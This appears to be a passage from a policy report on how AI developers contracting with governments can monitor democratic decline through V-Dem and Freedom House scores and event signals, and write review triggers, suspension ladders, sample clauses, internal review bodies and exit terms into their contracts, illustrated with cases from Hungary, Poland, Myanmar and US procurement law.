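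Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, scores countries from 0 to 100 on 25 questions worth up to four points each, and labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess each country, advisers vet their conclusions, and the analysts, advisers and staff agree on the final score by consensus. Freedom House gives no statistical range for its scores.

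V-Dem and Freedom House ratings can differ sharply. V-Dem lowered the United States from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025 on its scale of 0 to 1, with a 68 percent chance that the true figure lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Freedom House took off three points for the same year, leaving the country at 81 and still rated Free. That was the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). A rule triggered by a loss of a tenth of the scale would have responded to V-Dem's drop but not to Freedom House's.

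Both organisations published their 2026 editions in March, covering 2025. On that timetable, a purge of judges in January first affects a rating fourteen months later. Some of V-Dem's scores take longer to change, because its experts reassess elections only in years when a country holds one. V-Dem also recalculates every past score in each edition, so a country's score for a given year can cross a threshold years later.

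### The scores

These are V-Dem's liberal democracy scores, with the standard deviation in brackets. The 2019 figures come from V-Dem (2020) and the 2025 figures from Nord and colleagues.

| Country | 2019, as published in 2020 | 2025, as published in 2026 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.77 in 2009, 0.65 in 2010, 0.32 in 2023 |
| Poland | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.06) | About 0.41 in 2022 |
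| Myanmar | 0.25 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.005) | |
| United States | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.75 in 2024 |

Hungary's scores for 2009 and 2023 come from Saravakos (2026), in *The Autocracy Playbook*, a study of Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. The 2010 figure comes from a Cato Institute study, as reported in Hvylya's *Cato study maps how Hungary dropped to last place*. Poland's low point is its 2025 score minus the recovery that Nord and colleagues measured from 2022.

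### Three rules applied to three countries

The first rule gives a warning when a country's score is below 0.5. The second gives a warning when the score has fallen by at least 0.10 within three years, which is about two standard deviations for most countries. The third gives a warning when V-Dem reclassifies a country from democracy to autocracy, which happens roughly when E drops below 0.5.

For Hungary, the second rule compares 2009 with 2010. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.65, a drop of 0.12, so the score for 2010, the year Orbán returned to power, triggers the rule. The drop is only slightly above the 0.10 threshold, and the two figures may come from different editions. If the real drop was slightly under 0.10, the rule would probably have been triggered a year or two later, because Saravakos found the steepest decline between 2010 and 2014.

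The first rule would have triggered between 2011 and 2019, as the score fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The third would have triggered by 2019, when V-Dem's *Rising Anti-Pluralism in Hungary's Fidesz Party* classifies the country as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds elections without real competition. Hungary's E for that year was 0.485, with a standard deviation of 0.063, so the true figure could easily have been above the threshold for democracy.

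| Rule | Hungary | Poland | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.5 | Between 2011 and 2019 | Between 2020 and 2022 | Already below in 2019 |
| Fall of 0.10 in three years | 2010, or soon after | Probably between 2016 and 2019 | 2021 |
| Democracy to autocracy | By 2019 | Never | Never; V-Dem already rated it an autocracy |
| Documented surveillance abuse | Pegasus on a journalist's phone, 2019 | Pegasus on an opposition campaigner's phone, 2019 | Telenor's records handed to the junta, 2021 |

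The years are those the scores describe, and V-Dem publishes each score the following spring.

Amnesty International dated the Pegasus infections of Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian investigative reporter, to 2019. Citizen Lab found that Krzysztof Brejza was repeatedly hacked that year while he was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. If Hungary's 2019 score was the first to trigger the third rule, the warning would have reached suppliers in spring 2020, after Panyi's phone had been hacked. Poland's 2019 score was exactly 0.500, so it would not have triggered the first rule. Only the second rule would have had a good chance of warning a supplier to either country in time.

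That success is partly hindsight. V-Dem recruited its first experts between 2012 and 2014 and has published its yearly report only since 2017, so nobody could have read Hungary's 2010 score in 2011. The experts who later rated 2010 also knew what Orbán did next. Freedom House was publishing ratings at the time, but it did not downgrade Hungary from Free to Partly Free until 2019, according to Hvylya.

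The second rule would also trigger reviews often. V-Dem uses a similar threshold, a change of 0.10 on its electoral index, for its list of 44 declining countries. A developer with thirty government customers spread evenly around the world might have seven or eight under review at any time. That number would be manageable if a review meant asking questions, but far too high if it meant suspending service.

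### Declines that no rule catches

Italy's score was 0.77 for 2019 in the 2020 edition and 0.64 for 2025 in the latest one. If the decline was steady, it came to about 0.07 every three years, which is too slow to trigger the second rule, and Italy is still well above 0.5. V-Dem first listed Italy as moving towards autocracy in March 2026, more than a year after Paragon reportedly dropped the Italian agencies.

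A developer can catch a slow decline by comparing each new score with the score when it signed, instead of looking back only three years. A supplier that signed with Italy in 2019 would have seen a fall of 0.13 this way. The comparison would not have helped Paragon, whose contract with Italy's foreign intelligence agency dated from December 2023.

The second rule also stops giving warnings once a government has finished dismantling the checks on its power. Hungary's score fell by only about 0.08 between 2019 and 2023. A developer that signed a contract with an Orbán ministry in 2020 and watched only for falls would probably have received no warning. It would also have needed the first rule, because V-Dem already classed the country as an autocracy.

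### Coups

A yearly rating cannot give a supplier warning of a sudden seizure of power. V-Dem's score for Myanmar in 2020 came out the month after the coup of 1 February 2021. The next score, which reflected the coup, came out in March 2022, the month Telenor completed the sale of its Myanmar business to M1 Group.

Myanmar's low score before the coup was more useful. It was 0.25 for 2019, far below any sensible threshold, even though the country had been holding elections. A rule requiring an exit plan for every country below 0.5 would have made Telenor decide what data to keep and how to leave while it still had time.

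### Different indices, different answers

Serbia scored 0.25 on V-Dem's index for 2019, so a supplier using that index would have put it under review years before the Pegasus and Cellebrite cases there. The Democracy Index, which Sandvine used, still rated Serbia a flawed democracy in 2023. For a supplier to Serbia, the choice of index would have mattered much more than whether the threshold for review was 0.5 or 0.4.

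The categories these organisations publish are also cruder than the scores. In a commentary in Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between regime types "arbitrary" and point out that countries in different categories may be very similar. They add that 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change on the liberal democracy index from 2024 to 2025. A one-year comparison would therefore miss nearly every country that is declining slowly, and a rule triggered by smaller changes would often be triggered by noise.

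### When a country recovers

Law and Justice lost power in Poland after the 2023 election, and Nord and colleagues report that the new government began restoring checks immediately. A developer using the first rule would have waited until at least spring 2024 for a score that reflected any of this. The wait is longer in Hungary, where Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026. Hungary's latest score is still 0.32, and V-Dem is unlikely to publish one that covers the change before spring 2027. Until then, a strict rule would treat Magyar's ministries the same as Orbán's.

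It would also be a mistake to lift restrictions as soon as a new government is elected. Zambia restored its democracy by 2022 under a new president, but V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again for 2025. Poland's score remains below its 2015 level, partly because some of the Law and Justice party's changes have been hard to undo.

In Hungary, Orbán's government wrote many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. Tisza has that majority. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) reports that the party has nearly 70 percent of the seats, but says it remains to be seen how far voters have rejected Orbán's model as well as Orbán. A developer could start serving a hospital or a records office again quite soon. For a security agency, it would be safer to wait until parliament has changed the laws governing the agency and an independent court can hear complaints about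 it.

### Do expert ratings overstate decline?

Some political scientists think expert ratings exaggerate how much democracy has declined. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that gloomy news may have influenced the experts, or that leaders may be using subtler methods that these indicators miss. They could not rule out a major decline that only expert judgment would detect.

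*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* similarly found no change or, at most, a modest decline in the average level of democracy. It concluded that Freedom House's scores in particular do not track recent patterns in the observable data.

Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. Little and Meng counted things that are easy to observe, such as lethal attacks on journalists. In October 2016, the owner of Népszabadság, Hungary's largest daily newspaper, shut it without notice, and Saravakos reports that staff arrived to find the offices locked. Two years later, the owners of about 476 media outlets aligned with the governing party gave them to a single foundation on one day. A count of attacks would include neither event, while V-Dem's score for Hungarian freedom of expression fell from 0.95 to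 0.50 between 2009 and 2023.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examined surveys of experts on American democracy and found that those who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This suggests that V-Dem did not choose unusually pessimistic experts, but the comparison could not detect pessimism shared by the whole profession.

The dispute matters less to a developer than it first appears. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, Little and Meng say that their claim concerns global trends and that they do not argue that any individual case is miscoded. A developer deciding about Hungary needs to know whether Hungary's score is right. If experts everywhere had become slightly too pessimistic, the second rule would produce more false alarms, which is another reason for it to trigger only a review.

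Election results are a poor substitute for expert ratings here. Poland's governing party lost in 2023 and Hungary's in 2026, so both countries pass the test of whether voters can remove a government. Yet Panyi and Brejza were hacked years before those elections.

A customer can more fairly object that V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, so a minister whose contract is under review cannot find out who rated the country. V-Dem has good reasons for this, since some experts could be in danger at home, and governments have an incentive to influence ratings that affect their standing. Contracts that depended on the ratings would increase that incentive. A supplier that relied on the ratings alone would also be giving the minister a reason that neither of them could check.

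### Faster signals

Events such as new laws and arrests become public long before the next rating. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) says that event data are good for showing how erosion happens in practice but hard to combine into comparisons between countries. This weakness matters less to a developer checking whether one customer has changed, because the developer can compare the country with its own past.

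Changes to the courts are probably the most useful signal. Populism Index records that Hungary enlarged its Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 in 2011, and that the governing party's majority in parliament had appointed 11 of them by the end of 2014. In March 2013, a constitutional amendment cancelled the court's rulings from before the new constitution took effect. Each step had a date and an official text. Parliament adopted the new constitution on 18 April 2011, and on the ratings' current timetable, the first one to reflect it would have appeared eleven months later. Court changes also bear directly on whether people can challenge a ministry's spying on them.

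New surveillance laws matter most to a developer that has accepted an "all lawful uses" clause. They are also the only signal here that usually gives advance notice, since a bill is public before it takes effect. But healthy democracies expand surveillance too, often after a terrorist attack, so the developer has to read the law to see whether a judge must still approve each search, a requirement that Turkey's intelligence law dropped.

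Emergency decrees give the fastest warning but also the most false alarms. Many sound democracies governed by decree during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example. A decree with no end date, or one that parliament cannot revoke, deserves more attention than one that expires in a month. Even a decree can come too late to serve as a warning. When Myanmar's generals declared a state of emergency on the day of the coup, soldiers had already forced their way into Telenor's data centres.

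Arrests of journalists are the strongest evidence of harm, but they tend to come late, and outsiders learn of them only while someone is free to report them. Orbán's government weakened the press mainly through ownership and state advertising, so a list of warning signs that included only arrests would have missed much of what happened. Changes in who owns the main newspapers and broadcasters also belong on the list.

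Misuse of state data is easy to overlook. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the Hungarian government misused personal data to spread the governing party's campaign messages. A developer whose model sorts letters for a Hungarian records office should take this finding more seriously than a fall of a few hundredths in a rating, because the finding concerns the kind of files the model handles.

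In November 2026, Freedom House launched a quarterly assessment of American democracy, so suppliers to the US government don't have to wait as long for an update. For most other countries, a developer would have to keep its own dated list of events that affect democracy, with help from local lawyers and press freedom groups.

A single event proves little, so a sensible test would require two different kinds of event within a year, such as a change to the courts and a surveillance law. Hungary would have met a version of this test in 2011, when parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court and passed an election law that redrew every constituency. Nobody knows how often a healthy democracy would meet it. A developer could check by applying the test to ten years of events in a few stable democracies before relying on it.

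## Writing reviews and termination triggers into the contract

If a government packs a court or passes a new surveillance law and the contract does not cover the situation, the supplier has to choose between carrying on and breaking the agreement. The best time to agree on reviews and termination triggers is before signing, when the supplier has accused nobody and ministers do not expect the terms to affect them.

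### Four kinds of trigger

A contract can tie a review to the country, the agency, the use of the product or a refusal to cooperate.

| Trigger | Example from the interior ministry | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Parliament gives the government control over who becomes a judge | Abuse by an agency in a healthy democracy |
| Agency | The security police take over the records office | Misconduct that nobody has exposed |
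| Use | One office's requests triple in a month | Careful users, and any system the supplier cannot see |
| Refusal to cooperate | The ministry turns away the agreed auditor | A client that cooperates but lies |

A customer's refusal to cooperate with a review is the most dependable signal because the developer can always observe it. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may not see any prompts, but it knows whether the ministry answered its letter. But honest agencies also refuse things, as the Italian services did when they rejected Paragon's audit. The contract therefore needs a check narrow enough for an honest agency to accept, or the developer will learn very little from a refusal.

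A trigger can work automatically or leave the supplier a choice. An automatic trigger guards against the supplier's reluctance to act, because a manager who has to decide whether a new law is bad enough will probably hear from the sales team first. It is also less insulting to the government, since the supplier can point to a clause and a date instead of its opinion. But a fixed rule produces false alarms, as the one that would have caught Hungary early does.

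It makes sense to automate steps with minor consequences and leave more serious ones to human judgment. A new law on judges, for example, would automatically trigger a review, and people would then decide whether to go further. However, automatic suspension is fair when the client refuses to cooperate with an audit, because the client can end the refusal in a day by letting the auditor in.

### A ladder of responses

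Each step in this version needs stronger evidence than the one before it, because a mistake does more damage.

| Step | Evidence needed | Notice | Who decides | How the client can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any trigger | None; the client has 15 working days to reply | The supplier's compliance head | In writing or at a meeting |
| Extra logging | A country or agency trigger, or an incomplete answer | 14 days | The compliance head | By proposing another measure that would show the same thing |
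| Removal of a function | A pattern of use that the client has not explained | 72 hours | A review committee without sales staff | By explaining the pattern or letting the auditor check |
| Suspension of one office | Reasonable grounds to believe the office has broken a ban, or refusal of an answer or audit | 72 hours for a broken ban, 15 days for a refusal | The committee; automatic after a refusal | By admitting the auditor, or appealing to an agreed outside expert while the suspension stands |
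| Termination | An auditor's finding, a court judgment, or 90 days of suspension without a remedy | 30 days, longer for essential services | The chief executive, on the committee's written advice | By fixing the breach within the notice period |

The 72 hours and the 15 days for obstruction come from *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by someone who recently left Google DeepMind. The other periods are illustrative.

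The contract should let the supplier skip steps. If a court finds that an office has been spying on editors, for example, the supplier should not have to spend 15 working days asking questions before it acts. The contract should also let an office regain a function within a few days after the auditor clears the office.

The extra logging would only count requests by size, type and time of day, so it would not create another archive of private text.

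If the ministry runs its own copy of the model, the developer loses most of its intermediate responses. It can still ask questions, but it cannot remove a function or suspend an office's access unless the software needs a licence key that expires.

### Sample clauses

The developer and the interior ministry might sign something like this:

1. Only the offices in Schedule A may use the model, and only to translate and sort the documents listed there. A new office or purpose needs the supplier's written consent.
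2. Nobody may use the model to build files on people because of what they publish, believe or peacefully protest about, even if national law allows it.
3. The parties review this contract every April, and within 30 days of any event in Schedule B.
4. The supplier counts each office's requests every month. After an event in Schedule B it may, on 14 days' notice, also count them by type of document and time of day. The ministry keeps the text for 90 days, and longer if either side reports a possible breach.
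5. The ministry answers written questions within 15 working days. If doubt remains, the auditor in Schedule C inspects the text and reports only whether the ministry has kept clauses 1 and 2.
6. If a pattern of use remains unexplained, the supplier may switch off the function concerned on 72 hours' notice. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that an office has broken clause 2, it may suspend that office on the same notice.
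7. If the ministry refuses an answer or an audit, the supplier suspends the office concerned 15 days later, unless the ministry gives way first.
8. If an office stays suspended for 90 days, the supplier may end its access on 30 days' notice. It may end the whole contract if the auditor or a court finds a breach of clause 2.
9. The services in Schedule D continue for up to six months after a suspension or termination, for their listed purpose only.
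10. A supplier that acts under clauses 6 to 9 does not breach this contract. It refunds fees for any service it withholds and owes nothing more.

Schedule B would list a law that changes how the state appoints or dismisses judges, a law that lets officials read private messages without a judge's approval, a fall of 0.10 in V-Dem's liberal democracy score since signing, the transfer of a listed office to another body, and a credible published report that a listed office has misused personal data.

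A breach of clause 1 is easier to establish than a breach of clause 2. The Italian services argued that they had watched two activists over suspected links to irregular immigration, and the ministry could give a similar reason for any file on a journalist. Under clause 1, the ministry's reasons do not matter. The press unit is not in Schedule A, so any use it makes of the model breaks the contract, and nobody has to agree on who counts as a journalist.

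Clause 2 is still necessary in case a listed office starts doing the press unit's work. Its closing words guard against a government that rewrites the law. Allison-Hope and Levine recommend international human rights law as the standard, and a longer version of the clause could name the treaties the country has ratified.

### Published human rights clauses

Most model human rights clauses, such as the American Bar Association's, cover supply chains, in which a buyer binds a factory and can withhold payment or orders. A company selling to a government is in the opposite position, because it wants to bind the party that pays it.

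NSO Group is in that position too, and some of its terms would suit an AI contract. Customers that confirm a violation must take remedial action, which may include deleting the data they obtained and disciplining the staff responsible. NSO has also built an "operator statement" into its software, in which an officer has to name the legal provision, the supporting documents and the authority that approved the target before each installation. At the end of 2023, NSO was still working out which customers would have to use it.

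An AI developer could use a simpler version of the operator statement. Before uploading a large batch of documents, an official would choose a purpose from Schedule A and enter a name. A false entry is easier to prove than misuse, and some officials will hesitate to sign one, though this would not stop a determined liar.

NSO's terms are weak because they make customers investigate themselves. NSO also concedes that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can enforce against a sovereign government. The sample clauses therefore depend mostly on steps the developer can take without the ministry's help.

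### The clauses over four years

Suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers and the contract lasts four years.

| Date | What happens | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The parties sign. Schedule A lists the asylum office, the police correspondence office and the records office. V-Dem's latest score for the country is 0.70 | |
| April 2028 | The score is 0.68 and the traffic matches the workload | The yearly review changes nothing |
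| 12 September 2028 | Parliament gives the government control over judicial appointments | A review opens by 12 October. From 1 November the developer also counts requests by type and time of day |
| March 2029 | V-Dem publishes a score of 0.58 | The fall since signing is 0.12, a second Schedule B event. The extra counts stay in place |
| January 2030 | A new press unit starts using the records office's account | Nothing yet |
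| 4 March 2030 | February's traffic is three times the usual level, mostly short recent texts instead of scanned records | The developer asks why |
| 25 March 2030 | The ministry blames a backlog | The answer does not explain the short texts. On 27 March the developer calls in the auditor and gives notice that it will switch off sorting for the office |
| 30 March 2030 | | Sorting stops; translation continues |
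| 5 April 2030 | The ministry refuses the auditor, citing state security | The 15 days begin |
| 20 April 2030 | The ministry has not given way | The developer suspends the office, except for translating birth and marriage certificates, a Schedule D service |
| 19 July 2030 | The office has been suspended for 90 days | The developer gives notice, and the office's access ends on 18 August |
| 20 October 2030 | Six months have passed since the suspension | Certificate translation ends |
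| 31 March 2031 | The contract expires | The developer offers to renew for the other two offices if the auditor can inspect them. The ministry declines |

The law on judges never interrupted the service. It only led the developer to count requests more closely, and those counts later exposed the press unit. The democracy score added nothing in this case because the developer already knew about the law. The developer never proved that anyone was keeping files on journalists, but the contract let it act on an unexplained pattern and a refusal.

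The press unit still had the sorting function for about three months, and it keeps any files it made. It could have avoided detection by spreading its work across all three offices or by growing slowly. The suspension also took a useful tool away from the records office's ordinary clerks because of what another unit did.

If the ministry had run its own copy with a licence key that expired every 1 April, the outcome would have depended on luck. In this example, the developer received an unsatisfactory answer a week before it had to issue the next key, so it could have withheld the key. If the press unit had started in May, it could have used the model for about eleven months before the key expired. A three-month key would shorten that period considerably.

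### The duty to keep working under US contracts

Such a ladder is difficult to use in US federal contracts. The standard disputes clause, quoted in Mondaq's *Contract spotlight the duty to perform during disputes*, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved, and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. A developer that believes an agency is misusing its model must therefore keep supplying it during the dispute. If the developer refuses the officer's instructions, the tribunals that hear these disputes will generally treat it as having abandoned or repudiated the contract, according to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*.

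The ordinary wording covers claims "arising under" the contract. FAR's *Obligation to continue performance*, part of the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines these as claims that a clause in the contract can resolve. The duty to keep working might therefore not apply when the contract offers no remedy for a breach, but agencies can use a stricter version that also covers claims relating to the contract. NASA FAR Supplement's *Disputes and Appeals* requires NASA's contracting officers to use it when continued work is vital to national security, public health or essential services that the agency could not quickly buy elsewhere. A similar rule would easily cover military AI.

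The terms that the General Services Administration (GSA) adds to commercial purchases are more explicit. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, a supplier may not revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract". The developer should therefore negotiate its right to suspend into the contract itself, because GSA's terms override conflicting ones in a supplier's standard licence. It has to do this before the award, since any later change that reduces the government's rights needs the government's agreement. If the developer tightens its acceptable use policy two years into the contract, the change will probably not affect that agency.

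GSA's terms also rule out injunctions against the United States unless a statute explicitly provides for them. A developer that wins its dispute will usually get money, which is a poor remedy if it wanted the use to stop. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the payment may come months or years after the contested use.

How much room a developer has depends on how the agency buys. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, sets out the main routes:

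| How the agency buys | Where the terms come from | What this means for the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point | Limits on use usually carry over, but the duty to keep working applies |
| Add-on to an existing software licence | The existing agreement | Changing the AI terms means reopening the whole deal |
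| Order from a GSA Schedule, a central catalogue of suppliers | The master agreement with GSA | The developer has to settle the clauses with GSA, not the agency |
| Negotiated procurement | Bargaining within the federal rules | There is room for tailored clauses, but agencies often avoid this slow route |
| Other transaction agreement, used for research and prototypes | Whatever the parties agree | A duty to keep working exists only if the parties include one |

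The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In principle, these agreements offer the most freedom to include a ladder, but since January the department's policy has been to demand "any lawful use" terms. The agreements also leave the developer with no fallback if it forgets to include a disputes procedure. When a contractor builds the model into its own product, the developer's rights come from its commercial agreement with that contractor. The developer may then be free to stop supplying the model, but doing so could put the contractor in breach of its own contract.

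A developer with technical control also needs its contract to specify whether its filters or the government's usage rights prevail when they conflict. Tillipman raises the case where the government may use a system for all lawful purposes but the developer's filters block a lawful request. OpenAI's published terms do not settle which would prevail. The sample contract avoids the question by limiting the permitted purposes in clause 1.

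The outlook for civilian agencies has improved since March, when the General Services Administration's draft included a licence for any lawful government purpose. The agency published a revised draft in June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls substantial pushback from industry. The new licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract. The agency also dropped the rule that a model could not refuse requests because of its supplier's policies, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. If the revised draft becomes final, a federal version of clause 1 would fit it well, though the duty to keep working during a dispute would remain.

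### Classified work, immunity and the cost of leaving

A security-cleared employee may know that an agency is breaking the contract but be unable to tell the people who could act on it. The Framework would let cleared reviewers examine the details and give uncleared colleagues a short summary without secrets, such as whether the system meets the company's standard and roughly why. It treats that summary as the company's own work, which the government cannot classify. A government lawyer might well disagree, and an employee who guessed wrong could go to prison. The contract should therefore name the people who may receive such a summary and have the agency approve its format in advance. The Framework recommends that the company decline any contract whose secrecy rules would prevent it from monitoring high-risk uses.

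Outside the United States, a supplier may face sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not judge another state. Many countries make an exception for commercial contracts, and a government can waive its immunity in the contract. Even if the supplier wins a judgment, courts may let it seize few of the ministry's assets. Arbitration in a neutral country is probably most useful for defending the supplier if the ministry claims that a suspension was a breach.

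A government's immunity from lawsuits does not protect its suppliers. The Framework cites a 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a military contractor, for conspiring to commit torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, even though the victims could not sue the US government. No court has yet applied similar reasoning to an AI developer, but the ruling gives developers a self-interested reason to keep records of their reviews.

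Governments can also make it expensive for a supplier to leave. A US agency that terminates a supplier for default can usually charge it the extra cost of a replacement, and the supplier may have to disclose the termination when it bids for other work. Other contracts set a fixed sum for each day of missed service, and Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly forbids restrictions altogether. Clause 10 therefore states that the contract allows suspension. The ministry is more likely to accept a suspension if it gets its unused fees back and had a fair chance to fix the problem. The General Services Administration's June draft protects contractors in a similar way. They pay to remove a model only if they fail to correct a breach of the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles" after specific written notice.

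### A review body inside the company

Someone at the developer has to open the review, and the staff who work most closely with the client often have a reason not to. The Framework, designed with Google in mind, proposes a review body of seven senior staff. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government and one from another field, such as the law of war. Members from the government teams could not review their own deals.

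The review body would apply two red lines. The first requires human control over each decision to use force. The second bans using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. The body would have ten working days, and ten more if necessary, to check any contract that might cross either line. It would review each of those contracts again every year, and any two members could reopen a contract at any time.

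The body could not block a contract. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead anyway after giving written reasons. The yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times this had happened. Employees could ask whether their project was going ahead despite a finding and, if so, refuse to work on it. The company would also have to give AI staff 30 days' notice before weakening or dissolving the body, and disclose any unresolved findings. The aim was to prevent a repeat of Google's retreat from its 2018 AI principles.

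The interior ministry example shows where the design is weak. The Framework treats translation as low-risk, so the 2027 contract would have taken effect on signature and been checked within 15 working days. After that, it might have been included in a yearly sample. Two members could have reopened the contract in response to the law on judges, but nothing would have required them to, because the proposal has no country trigger. The press unit's work would have crossed the second red line, but the rule against starting an analysis because of someone's political expression applies only if that is the sole reason, and the ministry would surely have found another.

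The secrecy of the findings is a more serious flaw. A company lawyer would attend every meeting to make the findings legally privileged, so a victim's lawyers could not obtain them. The company could still disclose them when they helped its case. This arrangement may persuade executives to accept the body, but it fits badly with the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company that contributed to harm should help to remedy it.

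A developer could fix much of this by adding the Schedule B events to the body's rules, giving a seat to someone from outside the company and publishing the number of overrides. The proposal gives the body one binding power, which is worth keeping as it is. Nobody could remove the monitoring and suspension tools from a high-risk deployment without the body's approval, so a sales team could not give them up to win a contract.

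### Exit terms

The end of a contract raises separate questions about data, models and people who depend on the service.

The ministry should get a usable copy of its data before the developer deletes its own. If anyone has reported misuse, the auditor or a court should also hold a sealed copy of the relevant logs and the files on journalists, because deleting them would protect the officials responsible. A clause like NSO's, which lets a customer remedy misuse by deleting what it collected, should require the customer to preserve a copy for the victims' lawyers first.

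Models are harder, because a government may claim the version it paid to have adapted. According to PubKGroup, the General Services Administration's June draft gives the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. A version fine-tuned on a ministry's records could plausibly count as a custom development or as part of the underlying model, so the contract should state explicitly who owns it. It is safest for the developer to return the training data, destroy the adapted version and never hand over the weights. If the ministry insists on its own copy, the Framework suggests supplying a narrow model for the agreed task, with other abilities removed as far as possible, under a licence that expires after 12 months.

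Patients and benefit claimants are the people most likely to suffer from a sudden exit. The developer should give each hospital or benefits office its own account from the start, and preferably its own contract, so that it can cut off a police unit without interrupting their service. Schedule D lists the services that would endanger someone's health, income or home if they stopped. A ministry has an incentive to list its whole workload, so for each service the developer should ask what would happen to a real person if it were down for a week.

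Six months of continued service will achieve little if nobody uses the time to prepare for the switch. President Trump gave departments six months to phase out Claude. In late October, the military was reportedly still struggling to remove it from critical systems (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The contract could require the hospital to run its most important tasks on a substitute for one day a year. Under the Framework, if an immediate suspension would put people in danger, the company instead restricts particular functions while it investigates.

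A government sometimes needs more help in an emergency, even while its conduct is in question. In the weeks after the 7 October 2023 attack, Microsoft gave Israel limited emergency support to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests, refused others, and treated the support as temporary. A contract can allow emergency access but require a named approver and an end date, so that the access does not become permanent.

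### Would a government sign?

The first objection is that developers will lose sales, and some will. OpenAI, Google and xAI won Pentagon business on terms that Anthropic refused. But governments routinely accept limits on commercial software, and the rules for commercial purchases do not require a supplier to give the government broader rights than its other customers get, according to Washington Technology. The June draft also shows that a buyer can give ground when many suppliers object at once. Those suppliers objected through a public consultation, which is much safer than agreeing on terms in private.

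A developer that expects resistance should decide which clauses to give up. The Framework includes some provisions meant to be traded away, such as the right to take a finding to the company's board. In the ministry's contract, the democracy score could go first, since the other events in Schedule B would usually cover the same situations. The list of offices and purposes should go last, because a ministry's refusal to write down who will use the model and for what is itself a warning sign.

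The risk of retaliation is a stronger objection, at least in the United States. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military supply chains because the company had refused a contract term. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former officials from both parties warned in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Under the majority's reasoning, a right to suspend service might look like a power to disrupt military systems. Until the law changes, a developer selling to the Pentagon may do better with a short contract for a narrow purpose, which it is free not to renew. Federal contracts often let the agency extend them on its own, so the developer should check that its contract does not.

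Whether to publicize a dispute is a separate choice. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department. A ladder of escalating steps helps because the early ones are private, so a ministry can answer a question or admit an auditor without losing face. The developer can also offer the same clauses to every government, including its own, so that no customer can treat them as an accusation.

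The last objection is that nobody will use the clauses. A developer that depends on a ministry's money can always decide that the ministry's answer is satisfactory or that the pattern can be explained. Automatic steps help because the process then continues unless a manager stops it and signs for that decision. A yearly rehearsal would also help and would take little effort. The developer could suspend a test account under the contract's procedure and check whether the notice reaches the right official, the auditor still has a clearance, and the switch works.
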